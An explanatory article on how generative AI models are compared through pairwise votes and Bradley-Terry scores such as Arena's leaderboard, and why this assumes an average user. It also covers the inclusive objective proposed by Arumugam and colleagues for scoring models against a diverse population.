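# Evaluating generative AI for a diverse population instead of an average user

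## How AI models are compared, and the average user this assumes

A generative AI model is a program that produces new text, images or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar kind. Anyone choosing between the many models now available, or checking whether a new version improves on the old one, needs a way to compare their answers. An answer key is enough to grade sums or multiple-choice questions, but there is no key for a letter of condolence or advice about a family quarrel. Evaluators therefore usually show people two answers, ask which they prefer, and combine the votes into one score for each model.

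A generative AI model can give different responses to the same prompt. *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* (Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy, 2023) defines a generative AI as a function that maps each prompt to a probability distribution over possible responses. The answer a user sees is one sample from that distribution. Language models generate text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Asked to name a grey cat, a model might give "Smoky" a probability of 0.4 and "Ash" 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.3 over hundreds of other names. Ten people who send that prompt will get several different names.

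Those probabilities can hold information about how people differ. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to continue text from the web. Arumugam and colleagues point out that it comes to mimic the variation among the people who wrote that text. An ordinary comparison ignores this information because the person judging sees only one sample from each model.

### From a prompt to a leaderboard

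The best-known public comparison is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, called Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, the research collective that ran it, gave it a separate website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It then became a company called LMArena and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By January 2024, it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Arena has since reported more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

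In a single comparison, which Arena calls a battle, a visitor types any prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, and then presses one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after this vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, so a company's reputation cannot easily sway the result.

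Anyone who judges answers in this way is an annotator, whether a volunteer on Arena or a contractor working for a laboratory. Arena asks its annotators to compare answers instead of marking them out of ten because, Chiang and colleagues argue, it is hard to hold many different people to one grading standard. One person's seven may be another's nine. Annotators can choose the better of two answers without a shared scale, but their votes don't record how much better the chosen answer was or why they chose it.

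### From votes to a score

The simplest summary of such votes is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins, with a tie usually counted as half a win. A model that wins 50 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 30 has a win rate of 60 percent. The win rate is easy to interpret when two models answer the same prompts, but it can mislead when many models are compared, because a model that happened to face weak rivals looks strong. Arena makes this problem worse because, to save votes, it deliberately pairs models of similar strength more often, since those outcomes are hardest to predict. This pulls every model's win rate towards 50 percent.

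The standard remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a single strength p_i, a positive number, and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score s_i turns this into the form that most AI work uses:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

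Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and the higher-scoring model's chance of winning approaches one as the gap widens. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. A computer fits the scores by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that the platform would show that pair, so that frequently shown pairs don't dominate the fit.

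The scores can be used to predict votes between two models that have never been compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 60 percent of votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C by the same margin. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or about 69 percent of the time. A few thousand votes per model can therefore rank dozens of models in one list, if the assumption behind the multiplication is roughly right.

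Leaderboards usually convert the raw scores to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. (Arena once used Elo's method of calculation too, but switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.) For a gap of 50 points, dividing by 400 gives 0.125, and raising 10 to that power gives odds of about 1.33 to 1. The higher-rated model should win with probability 1.33 / 2.33, or about 0.57.

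Small rating gaps are typical near the top of a leaderboard. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated first and fiftieth place on Arena on 4 May 2026. The paper converts this gap to a win probability of 0.53, but the rating formula gives 0.57. The first-place model can therefore lose more than four in ten votes against the fiftieth-place model.

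Arena shows a margin of error and a range of plausible ranks beside each model's score. Both express uncertainty about the pooled score. They shrink as votes accumulate, and would do so even if the public were split into two camps that never agreed.

This is because the formula has a term for each model but none for the person voting. The basic calculation doesn't use any information about voters either. The example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published code behind the leaderboard, loads only three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. Suppose A wins 60 percent of its votes against B. The score would be the same whether every voter leaned slightly towards A and chose it six times in ten, or six voters in ten always chose A and the other four always chose B.

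*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60 percent of people rank them from a down to f, and 40 percent rank them in the reverse order. In a second, ten equal groups each have a different order, but all put f fourth. By design, every head-to-head total is the same in both populations, so they cannot be told apart from their pooled votes alone, and Bradley-Terry returns the same ranking for both, with f last. Yet f is the favourite of 40 percent of the first population and of nobody in the second.

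### The same votes as training data

Votes of this kind also help to make the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons between answers, train a second program to predict which answer people will choose, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that predictor. The second program is called a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual version as a Bradley-Terry model in which the competitors are individual answers. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above the score of the rejected one by minimising

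−log P(chosen beats rejected)

over the whole collection of votes, where P comes from the same formula as before. Once again there is a term for each answer and none for the annotator.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this method famous and introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank its models' outputs. It trained a reward model on the rankings, used that model to tune GPT-3, and then had contractors judge the outputs of the tuned models. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate, so the gain was not limited to the people whose rankings had trained the model.

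Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that the contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of judgments. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons. They warned that where people disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable", and gave the example of text about a minority group, where the views of that group's members might deserve more weight.

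Lambert describes RLHF as now only one of several components of post-training, alongside newer methods that reward a model for answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Preference training now mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, where people's tastes are likely to differ most, yet it still uses a single score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model trained with a Bradley-Terry objective to give each answer one number, and treats that number as a proxy for the answer's quality. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises the general practice for assuming that one reward function can represent everybody's preferences, when annotators may want different things.

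Evaluations sometimes feed directly into model development, so a flaw in how models are compared can end up in the models themselves. Arena tests unreleased models under code names and, according to its *How It Works*, shares some visitor feedback with developers to help them build better models.

### The representative individual

Arumugam and colleagues called this assumed user a "representative individual", an imagined person whose preferences stand in for those of the whole population. They argued that prevailing methods of comparison reward answers that serve this person. They also claimed that counting wins favours models that give everyone the same answer, a claim discussed in the next section.

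The phrase comes from economics, where many models of a national economy treat all its consumers as one. Kirman (1992) criticized this practice in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* Even when economists can construct an individual whose purchases match the population's total purchases, Kirman showed that this individual may not want what the population's members want. The constructed individual may prefer situation a to situation b while every real person prefers b to a.

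Equipment designers had met a related problem forty years earlier. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, searched the body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel for men who fell within roughly the middle 30 percent on each of ten dimensions that matter for clothing. Of these, 1,055 were of about average height. Adding chest circumference left 302, and adding sleeve length left 143. Two men remained after nine measurements and none after the tenth. The result is largely arithmetic, because a series of conditions that each exclude half or more of the remaining candidates soon excludes everybody. The same would apply to an average chatbot user, who would have to be average in patience, expertise, taste in humour and tolerance for risk all at once.

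"The average user" can mean at least three things, which an invented example can help distinguish. Ten people rate a short answer and a long one from 0 to 10. Six mildly prefer the short answer, giving it 6 and the long one 5. The other four need the detail, and give the short answer 1 and the long one 9.

| Meaning of "average user" | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Mean preference | The long answer wins, with an average rating of 6.6 against 4.0 |
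| Majority's preference | The short answer wins, by six people to four |
| A randomly drawn person | Prefers the short answer with probability 0.6 and the long one with probability 0.4 |

Pairwise votes alone cannot reveal the mean preference, because they don't record how strongly people feel. Bradley-Terry makes up for this with an assumption. In the version that Arumugam and colleagues use in their proofs, each person's liking for an answer is a value common to everyone plus a random deviation, and the deviations have the same distribution for every answer. Under this assumption, the score measures the common value. In the example above, the assumption is false, and the votes would put the short answer about 70 Elo points ahead even though its mean rating is much lower.

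The majority's preference is easier to recover. When a fair sample of people compares two fixed answers, a win rate above one half means that most people prefer the winner, but it gives no information about the four who needed the detail.

The pooled score is easiest to defend as a forecast about a randomly drawn person. Estimating how a random vote will go does not require assuming that people are alike, and Chiang and colleagues note that the margins of error for Bradley-Terry scores can be kept valid in large samples even when the formula does not describe the votes correctly. The forecast becomes misleading when someone treats it as advice and concludes that the top-ranked model is best for every user, or for any particular user.

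*Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* assumes in its theory that each annotator is drawn at random from the human population. Arena's voters instead choose to take part, and 77 percent of the conversations in the early data were in English. Picking a vote at random also differs from picking a voter at random, because Arena lets visitors vote as often as they like. Someone who votes fifty times has fifty times the influence of someone who votes once, and the public data that Moondra and colleagues analysed do not identify the voters.

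## Why counting wins rewards giving everyone the same answer

In their case against counting wins, Arumugam and colleagues argue that a model can always match or improve its win rate by giving one fixed answer to each prompt. People have different favourites, so a fixed answer is the favourite of only some. They add that a model that gives only this answer no longer shows what it had learned about everyone else's favourites, which could have helped it serve them later. Because developers choose and train models partly by people's votes, they expect the models that reach the public to become less varied than the people who use them.

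The claim about fixed answers is a theorem with a short proof. The other claims depend on what people do with the answers and how much a prompt reveals about the person who wrote it.

### The score and the theorem

The score is called the agglomerative objective. Two models, M and R, answer the same T prompts. On each trial t, an annotator drawn at random from the population picks the answer they like better. L_t is 1 if M's answer wins and 0 if R's wins, and a coin toss settles ties. M's score is its number of wins:

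S(M, R) = L_1 + L_2 + … + L_T

Dividing by T gives the win rate. The paper's Theorem 2 shows that for any model M there is another model, F, that gives a single fixed answer to each prompt and whose expected score against M is at least as high as M's against F. F also has at least an even chance of scoring as high as M or higher.

To see why, take one prompt and one rival. For each possible answer y, let w(y) be the chance that a random annotator prefers y to whatever the rival produces. A model that gives answer y with probability P(y) wins with probability

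Σ P(y) · w(y)

which is a weighted average of the w(y) values. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. A model that always gives the answer with the largest w(y) therefore does at least as well as any mixture of answers.

When the rival is a copy of M, M wins half its contests, so the average of the w(y) values, weighted by M's probabilities, is one half. At least one answer must then have a w(y) of one half or more, and F gives that answer every time. Repeating this step for every prompt completes the proof.

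Suppose two thirds of people prefer answer 1 and one third prefer answer 2. The share of people who favour each possible answer is the population choice distribution. Arumugam and colleagues call a model maximally inclusive if its answer probabilities match this distribution, so here it gives answer 1 two thirds of the time. It competes against a fixed model that always gives answer 1. In two thirds of trials, both models give answer 1 and the coin toss splits the wins, so the fixed model wins 1/3 of all trials this way. In the remaining third, the inclusive model gives answer 2 and loses with probability 2/3, which adds another 2/9. In total, the fixed model wins 5/9 of trials.

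That is a lead of about 39 Elo points, close to the 50 that separated first and fiftieth place on Arena in May 2026. No developer would gain all 39, because many prompts do not divide people this way and rivals may already give everyone the same answer, but the reward is still large enough to matter.

The averaging argument applies to any score that averages over answers judged one at a time, not just to votes. One such score is the share of users who receive their favourite answer. In the example, the fixed model gives two thirds of people their favourite, while the inclusive model does so for only 5/9, because it often gives the minority's answer to someone in the majority. A user who reads only one answer is better off, on average, with the fixed model.

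The inclusive model's advantage appears when someone draws more than once. Two draws from it include the user's favourite 78 percent of the time, while a second draw from the fixed model adds nothing. As an example of this kind of use, Arumugam and colleagues describe an amateur writer who samples a few dozen articles on a topic and keeps the one whose style appeals most.

Generating several answers to a prompt and choosing among them does seem to help with real models. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a statistical model of users' tastes to about 115,000 Arena votes and used it to predict what simulated users would choose. They collected ten answers to each prompt from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they picked among the ten using a user's own tastes, the chosen answer beat a single Gemini answer in a predicted 61 percent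 of comparisons, compared with 56 percent when they used the average user's tastes.

### What a planner loses

The paper's Theorem 5 concerns someone who uses a model in place of a survey. An everyday version of its construction is a caterer who must cook one dish for a crowd. Half the guests would choose lamb but don't mind lentils. The other half would choose lentils and won't eat lamb.

| Dish | Value to lamb-lovers | Value to lentil-lovers | Average value |
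|---|---|---|---|
| Lentils | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Lamb | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The caterer asks a model many times what a guest would like, then cooks the dish with the highest average value across the replies. If the model always replies "lamb", lamb appears to be worth 1 and lentils 2/3, so the caterer cooks lamb. But lamb is really worth 1/2 and lentils 5/6, so the caterer loses a third of a point. Asking a thousand more times would not help. The maximally inclusive model would reply "lentils" about half the time, and the caterer would soon see that lentils are the better choice.

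With an even split, the two models tie on win count, which is all the theorem shows. But if 51 percent of guests would choose lamb, the model that always replies "lamb" wins slightly more than half of its contests, even though lamb is worth 0.51 and lentils are worth 0.83.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. A planner whose payoff depends only on the most popular answer loses nothing by using the fixed model.

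### Winning answers that fail people

In the example with two answers, the fixed model never gives the minority its favourite. This is majority capture, and training can make it more extreme than the votes themselves. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives what reinforcement learning from human feedback would produce, if fully optimised, when people choose between two answers. The probability of each answer is proportional to

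(the starting model's probability) × p^(1/β)

where p is the share of people who prefer that answer and β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the starting one. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equal probability and people split two to one. With β at 1, the tuned model reproduces the two-to-one split. With β at 0.1, the odds become 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024 to 1, and the minority's answer almost disappears. Trivial differences grow too. A 55–45 split between two synonyms becomes 88–12.

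Preference votes are only one cause of this narrowing. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to produce answers in stated proportions and scored the error from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. They tested OLMo-2, whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. Its error was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after it learned to imitate example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A version of Mistral that, by its public description, had no reinforcement learning from human feedback also did much worse than its pretrained original. Changing how evaluators count votes would not remove the part of the narrowing that comes from imitation.

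A winning answer can also be nearly everyone's second choice. Suppose people rank three answers like this:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | C | B |
| 45% | B | C | A |
| 5% | C | A | B |
| 5% | C | B | A |

Only one person in ten likes C best, but C beats both A and B by 55 to 45. That makes C a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. A model that always gives C would also beat the maximally inclusive model in about 54.5 percent of trials.

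Whether C is a sensible compromise or a bland answer that few wanted depends on how much people like their second choice. If a favourite is worth 1, a second choice s and a last choice 0, C's average value is 0.10 + 0.90s and A's is 0.45 + 0.05s. C is better only if s exceeds about 0.41. With the same votes, C leads by 0.55 to about 0.48 if s is 0.5, but A leads by about 0.47 to 0.37 if s is 0.3.

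*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method based only on which of two answers won can always find the most preferred model. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, but its rival is slightly better on two others and so wins two votes to one. The proof concerns one developer weighing different prompts, but the same problem arises when an evaluator weighs different people.

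As a remedy, they collected more than 25,000 judgments from five annotators on how much each would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The annotators reported that each judgment took 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain vote. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on votes. However, no money changed hands, and the method rescales each annotator's figures to the same spread. The rescaling removes any record of one person caring more than another overall, and the compromise example would need that record.

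Votes can carry some information about how strongly people feel, because people choose more consistently when they care more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that many repeated votes from one person would reveal how strongly that person felt, but a single vote from each member of a varied population would not reveal this.

They also calculated the worst-case loss in average satisfaction. The calculation assumes that each person votes once and that voters whose preference is as strong as it can be pick the option they prefer 99 percent of the time. Under those assumptions, every possible method has some population for which it achieves only about two fifths of the best attainable average satisfaction. Ordinary populations may lose far less.

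### When a fixed answer can lose

Under Theorem 2, some fixed answer does at least as well as a mixture, but not necessarily better, and only against a rival whose answers are known. Both limits matter when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose one third of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X.

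Every fixed answer now loses two to one against some other answer, but a model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its contests against any opponent. The theorem still holds, because a fixed answer also wins half its contests against this mixture. Maximal lotteries, a method of comparing models that a later section explains, build on the fact that no opponent can beat the mixture on average.

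*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows when mixing is necessary. If no two answers tie, a fixed answer is safe against every rival exactly when it is a Condorcet winner. Such a winner can exist even when three answers form a cycle, because a fourth might beat all three.

When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, about 6 percent of the draws produced a cycle. They also proved that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of answers grows, provided that people's rankings are independent random draws and no answer has an overwhelming advantage. Real tastes are probably more orderly. Many people reject the same inaccurate or rambling answers, so cycles near the top are less likely than the theory suggests.

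A developer may have reason to settle on one answer even where a cycle exists. A leaderboard compares each model with a pool of rivals. If the pool is fixed, the win rate of a model that varies its answers is the average of those answers' win rates, so some single answer does at least as well as any mixture. A model added later could still beat that answer.

### Could users ask for what they want?

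The fixed model in Theorem 2 gives one answer per prompt, so people who write different prompts can still get different answers. One could therefore object that someone who wants a short, formal letter can say so, and someone who wants a choice can ask for five versions.

Arumugam and colleagues answered that spelling out every preference takes effort, and much of the value of generative AI comes from saving it. A single answer that listed every possibility would be too long to use. A user could instead ask for a random sample of answers, but annotators would have to judge which model's list looked more like a random sample. Psychologists have found that people are bad at judging randomness, even in coin flips.

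The point about effort is weaker than it was in 2023, because assistants can now remember users and add their preferences to the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues tested a version of this by turning each simulated user's tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as a preference for concise answers or for tables, and giving them to Gemini 2.5 Pro along with the prompt. The answers beat ordinary Gemini answers in a predicted 68 percent of comparisons when judged by the intended user's tastes, and in 49 percent when judged by the average user's. Instructions based on 40 earlier votes, instead of full knowledge of the user, kept 63 percent of the gain.

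These are predictions from the fitted model, with no new human votes. Links account for 42 percent of the gain, and the model counts a link in a response's favor whether or not it works. The calculation also assumes that a user's tastes stay the same from one request to the next, which cannot be confirmed with the Arena data.

Even a lasting preference does not apply to every request. A vegetarian choosing a restaurant for a friend's birthday may want to know where the steak is good. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations that call for different uses of the same remembered preference. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 percent of pairs, and gave suitable answers in both in only 4 to 18 percent.

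An assistant could avoid such mistakes by asking clarifying questions. But models tuned to follow instructions tend to answer vague requests directly and fill the gaps with assumptions, according to *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026). Asking may also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people worked through everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or did not. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, but people also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers with errors.

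Memory and questions therefore answer part of the objection about effort. They help least when people don't know what they want until they see it, like the writer browsing drafts. They also help little in a contest such as Arena, where visitors are anonymous and a model usually knows nothing about them beyond the conversation.

The reply about randomness applies narrowly. A user who asks for five versions of a letter needs only one they like, not a statistically faithful sample. Where the proportions matter, evaluators can check them against survey results without asking anyone to judge randomness.

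### Variety across samples and within one answer

A model can show variety by giving different answers to the same prompt or by including several options in one answer. Theorem 2 concerns only the first kind of variety, which a model can lose while still being able to describe how people differ.

Jang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. It gave the correct 70–30 split when they asked it to describe the same distribution in a single answer.

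Another test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different imagined people, one at a time. In the other, it estimated the population's answers in a single reply. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, the imagined people's answers differed from the real survey results by 0.46, and the single estimate differed by 0.22.

Arumugam and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning corrupts what a model learned about diverse preferences in pretraining. The survey result suggests that some useful knowledge can survive fine-tuning. The caterer could ask the model what share of guests would choose each dish instead of repeatedly asking it for one guest's choice. This works when there are only a few options, but nobody could list the probability of every possible letter of condolence. A score based on wins also gives developers no particular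 reason to preserve the knowledge behind such estimates.

Variety within an answer can also hide sameness across answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The effective number of metaphors, meaning the number of equally common metaphors that would produce the same variety, was 6.2 across all the answers. But 132 answers listed several metaphors, and among the answers that gave only one, the effective number was only 1.9.

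A menu can win votes as the compromise answer C does. Few people would choose it over the answer they wanted, but many may prefer it to an answer they dislike. A model that gives everyone the same menu still counts as a fixed-answer model under Theorem 2, though it may serve the minority much better than a model that gives everyone the majority's favourite.

People repeat themselves too, so repetition doesn't prove that a model has lost human variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the study didn't compare these with human answers, and that the river, a metaphor for time that the models repeated, is one of the oldest that people use.

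*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares AI models' answers with people's answers to the same prompts in 13 languages. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical, repeated answers from one model averaged 0.86, answers from different models averaged 0.75, and answers from different people averaged 0.66. Shared phrasing and layout can raise these scores, so they don't show how many ideas are missing.

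Users can recover some variety by changing the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unexpected metaphors or told the models to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

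## Scoring the probability a model gives to the answer people choose

Arumugam and colleagues proposed replacing win counts with what they call the inclusive objective, which uses the same votes. It scores a model by how much probability the model gave to the answer people chose, whichever model wrote it, whereas a win count depends on whether people liked the one answer the model produced. A model can lose a vote and still score well on the inclusive objective if it was quite likely to have given the winning answer itself.

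### How the score works

For each vote, the evaluator looks up two numbers from the model being scored: its probability for the chosen answer and its probability for the rejected one. The model earns

ln [ P(chosen) / (P(chosen) + P(rejected)) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best possible result is 0, for a model that gives the rejected answer no probability at all. Equal probabilities earn ln(1/2), or −0.69, and the result falls without limit as the chosen answer's share approaches zero. The evaluator adds up these results over all the votes, then repeats the calculation for the rival model with the rival's own probabilities.

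The fraction is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a model's probability for an answer in place of the answer's strength.

Arumugam and colleagues illustrate the score with three trials of the previous section's two-answer example, in which two thirds of people prefer answer 1. The mirroring model gives answer 1 with probability two thirds, and the fixed model always gives answer 1.

| Trial | Mirroring model gives | Fixed model gives | People choose | Mirroring model earns | Fixed model earns |
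|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ln(1/2) = −0.69 | ln(1/2) = −0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | ln(2/3) = −0.41 | ln(1) = 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | ln(1/3) = −1.10 | minus infinity |
| Total | | | | −2.20 | minus infinity |

The fixed model wins two of the three trials if a coin toss gives it the first, but the inclusive objective ranks the mirroring model higher. The paper gives the mirroring model's total as 2 ln(2/3) + ln(1/3), or −1.91. This counts the first trial as a choice between answers 1 and 2, but both models had given answer 1. Correcting the error doesn't change which model ranks higher, because a trial with two identical answers adds ln(1/2) to both totals.

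The infinite penalty makes the example look more lopsided than most real contests would be. Over many votes between these two answers, models with less extreme probabilities would average as follows:

| Probability given to answer 1 | Average result per vote |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.67 | −0.64 |
| 0.90 | −0.84 |
| 0.99 | −1.54 |

Overstating the size of a majority can lower a model's score more than failing to identify the majority. For example, a model that splits its probability evenly can score better than one that puts 90 percent on the majority's answer, even though only the second has identified the majority.

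### Why the matching model should win

The scoring is meant to make the maximally inclusive model win, which is the model that matches the population choice distribution. Each population has exactly one such model. The paper's Theorem 3 states that its expected inclusive score is at least as high as that of any model it is compared with, if people's preferences follow the multinomial logit model.

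The logit model is the version of Bradley-Terry described in the first section. Each person values an answer y at a shared value u(y) plus a random deviation. The deviations are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the standard Gumbel distribution, so the share of people whose favourite is y is proportional to e^u(y), and direct votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula with e^u(y) as the answer's strength.

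The maximally inclusive model's probabilities are the favourite shares. Putting two of them into the score's fraction cancels the common factor and leaves exactly the share of people who prefer one answer to the other in a direct vote. Call it q*, and call the rival's fraction for the same pair q. The maximally inclusive model's expected lead on that pair is then

q* ln(q*/q) + (1 − q*) ln((1 − q*)/(1 − q))

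This quantity is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so no other set of probabilities can have a better expected score than the true one. In the table above, predicting 0.67 scores better than predicting 0.90 by an average of 0.20, which is the divergence.

The proof treats each pair of answers separately, so it holds no matter who wrote them. An evaluator could therefore score a new model on votes from years ago, as long as someone kept the text of the answers, whereas counting wins requires new votes for every new model.

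Evaluators could not get the same result just by changing how they convert vote shares into points. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied contests in which a model's payoff is a function of the share of people who prefer its answer to its opponent's. They proved that no smooth, learnable function of this kind can guarantee that the contest's only stable solution is the intended set of answer probabilities, even when votes follow Bradley-Terry. Their proof does not apply to the inclusive objective because that objective uses the model's probabilities as well as the votes.

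### What a planner gains

Theorem 4 concerns the planner of the previous section, who samples answers from a model in place of a survey and takes the action with the highest average value. Suppose that values run from 0 to 1, and that the planner draws T samples to choose among A actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen action falls short of the best one by no more than

2√D + √((2/T) ln(2A/δ))

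where D is the KL divergence between the population's favourites and the model's answers. The second term covers bad luck in sampling. With 1,000 samples, 10 actions and 95 percent confidence it is about 0.11, and four times as many samples would halve it. The first term is zero for a maximally inclusive model. A divergence of 0.01 adds 0.2, although the paper's own proof supports a smaller addition of √(2D), or 0.14.

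A divergence of 0.01 is small, about what results when a model splits 60–40 and the public splits two to one. Once D passes 0.25, the first term exceeds 1 and the printed guarantee no longer rules anything out. D is infinite for a model that never gives an answer some people favour, such as the caterer's model that always replied "lamb".

Divergence accumulates token by token, so it easily exceeds 0.25 between long texts. But the theorem also holds when D measures only differences that affect the planner's values. For a caterer, those are differences in the dish, not in the wording of the reply.

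Theorem 4 doesn't use the logit assumption, so a model that matches the population is useful to planners whatever people's preferences are. The assumption is needed for the separate claim that the inclusive objective will select that model.

### The assumption about people

In the logit model, people can disagree about any one answer, but their disagreements don't form patterns across answers. Because the deviations are independent, someone who loved one long, detailed answer is no more likely than anyone else to love the next. Arumugam and colleagues wanted to preserve knowledge about groups with different tastes, but their main theorem assumes there are no such groups.

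The logit model also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options exist. The proof of Theorem 3 relies on this to derive people's votes between two answers from their favourites among all possible answers.

An invented population shows what happens when the assumption fails.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
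|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | a | b | c |
| 38% | c | b | a |
| 2% | b | a | c |
| 2% | b | c | a |

The maximally inclusive model gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.58, 0.04 and 0.38. Under the score's formula, it predicts that b will beat a in 6 percent of votes (0.04/0.62). But 42 percent of people prefer b to a, because everyone who likes c best ranks b second. A rival model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25.

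| Pair | Real vote | Maximally inclusive model predicts | Its average result | Rival predicts | Its average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 58–42 | 94–6 | −1.19 | 56–44 | −0.68 |
| b against c | 62–38 | 10–90 | −1.50 | 57–43 | −0.67 |
| a against c | 60–40 | 60–40 | −0.67 | 63–37 | −0.67 |

When the two models compete by generating answers themselves, the rival leads by about 0.22 per trial. It wins by answering b a third of the time, although b is the first choice of one person in 25. The inclusive objective, like a win count, can favour an answer that many people rank second and few rank first.

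Part of the problem is that head-to-head vote totals don't show how many people favour each answer. The first section described two populations with identical totals, although option f is the favourite of 40 percent of one and of nobody in the other. If the options are answers to one prompt, the maximally inclusive model would give f a probability of 0.4 for the first population and 0 for the second. But the expected inclusive score depends only on the head-to-head totals, so any given model would have the same expected score in both. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general proof that pairwise votes cannot identify the preferences of a mixed population, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

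When the possible answers are few enough to list, an evaluator can avoid the problem by asking each person for their favourite and scoring the model on ln P(favourite), the log of the probability it gives that answer. The maximally inclusive model then has the highest expected score, however preferences are distributed. In the example, it would average −0.81 and the rival −1.07.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward models instead of a single set of probabilities, and trains them so that the share preferring each answer matches the share of annotators who do. In the example, four reward models weighted 58, 38, 2 and 2 percent could reproduce every vote exactly. They could not show whether f had devoted supporters, because the votes don't contain that information.

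Real votes depart from the assumption, at least when people compare whole models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to check whether models' results against shared opponents predict their results against each other. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as lopsided as Bradley-Terry predicts, which turns a predicted 70 percent win rate into 76 percent. For different sizes of one model, the figure was 1.26. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent.

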